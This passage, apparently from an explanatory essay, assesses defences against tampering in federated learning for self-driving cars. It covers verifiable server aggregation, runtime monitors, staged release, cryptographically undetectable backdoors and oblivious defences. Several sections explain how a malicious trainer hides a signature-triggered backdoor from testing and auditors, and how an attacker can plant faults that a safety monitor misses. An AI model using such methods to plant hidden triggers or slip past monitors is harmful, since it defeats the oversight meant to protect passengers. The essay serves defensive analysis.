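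The server needs checking too. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos et al., 2026) presents a method for the server to prove that it filtered outliers and averaged the remaining updates as announced. Outsiders can verify the proof within minutes at the scale tested, and accuracy fell by less than 4% on average under attack. This removes the need to trust the server's calculations, but participants still have to trust the server with their updates, which it sees in full.

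### Testing the finished model

A carmaker could argue that most of this is unnecessary because passengers are exposed to the finished model, which it can freeze and test like any other. It can also release the model to a few cars first and add an independent runtime monitor, which watches the road and overrides dangerous commands. Central training doesn't guarantee clean data either, and nobody demands proof that every image in a data centre is clean.

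For ordinary faults, this is a good argument. Suppose the model makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 hours and the monitor misses one such mistake in 1,000. If the two fail independently, a dangerous mistake gets through once in 10 million hours. Neither system has to be nearly that reliable by itself, and nobody needs to know how the model was trained.

Staged release contributes less. A hundred cars each driving an hour a day cover 3,000 hours in a month. If no failures occur, the 3/N rule supports a failure rate below one in 1,000 hours. This would expose a bad release before it reached the whole fleet, but an attacker with a backdoor can wait until the release is complete to trigger it.

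An attacker also changes the calculation for the monitor, because the failures are no longer independent. Someone who knows that the monitor brakes for obstacles can plant a fault that doesn't involve one, such as ignoring a stop sign at a junction that looks empty. A monitor that could catch every dangerous decision would have to interpret the road about as well as the driving system does. It would probably need its own trained model, and the developer would have to show that the same participants hadn't influenced that model.

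False alarms also limit the monitor. If it checks the road ten times a second and raises a false alarm once in ten million checks, a car brakes for no reason about once every 280 hours of driving. For 10,000 cars that each drive an hour a day, that means about 36 false braking events a day, and some of those cars will have another vehicle close behind. Engineers will therefore make the monitor less sensitive, which makes attacks easier to hide from it.

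### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Testing has a theoretical limit. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how a malicious trainer can use a digital signature scheme to add a backdoor to any model. The altered model first checks whether part of the input, such as the last digits of the pixel values, forms a valid signature of the rest. If so, it gives the answer the attacker chose, and otherwise it behaves exactly like the original.

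Only someone with the secret key can produce an input that triggers the backdoor, because the input must contain a valid signature. If a random image has a 1 in 2^128 chance of containing one, the probability of triggering the backdoor during thirty million hours of driving, at ten images a second, is about 3 in 10^27. Cleverer tests don't help, because finding a trigger efficiently would mean forging a signature.

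This version of the backdoor is undetectable only to someone who can run the model but not inspect its internals. For models built on random features, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* shows that a backdoor can stay hidden even from an auditor who has the weights and the training data. The attacker follows the prescribed training method on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers, so a proof of training would have to cover those too.

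The results rest on standard cryptographic assumptions. A more limiting assumption is that the attacker controls the training, as a server operator or a supplier of a finished model does. One car among thousands lacks that control, and the paper's constructions don't show how it could build a signature check into a shared network through small updates that the server averages with others. The white-box proof covers specific learning methods and not the deep networks that cars use, although this doesn't mean those networks are safe.

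An attacker who plants a backdoor may have difficulty getting its trigger to the model. A signature hidden in the last digits of the pixel values would be unlikely to survive being printed on a sign and photographed through a windscreen in the rain. Malware in the camera could insert the signature exactly, but malware with that much access could often cause a crash more directly. A backdoor triggered by a sticker has to tolerate changes in distance and light, which should also make it easier for testers to find, whether by accident or by searching.

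Later work looks for ways to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) does this for problems where the right answer for one input can be calculated from the answers for other, random inputs. Suppose the right answer is always three times the input, but a backdoored model answers 100 when the input is 5. The user picks a random number, such as 12, adds it to 5, and asks the model about 17 and 12. The model answers 51 and 36, and the difference is 15, the right answer. The attacker can't prepare for this, because the inputs that reach the model are random.

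The method needs no access to the weights, so a carmaker could in principle apply it to a supplier's sealed model. But it relies on the correct outputs having a known structure, and steering angles have no obvious one. Adding a random image to a road scene doesn't produce another road scene, so the correct steering angle for the result is unknown.
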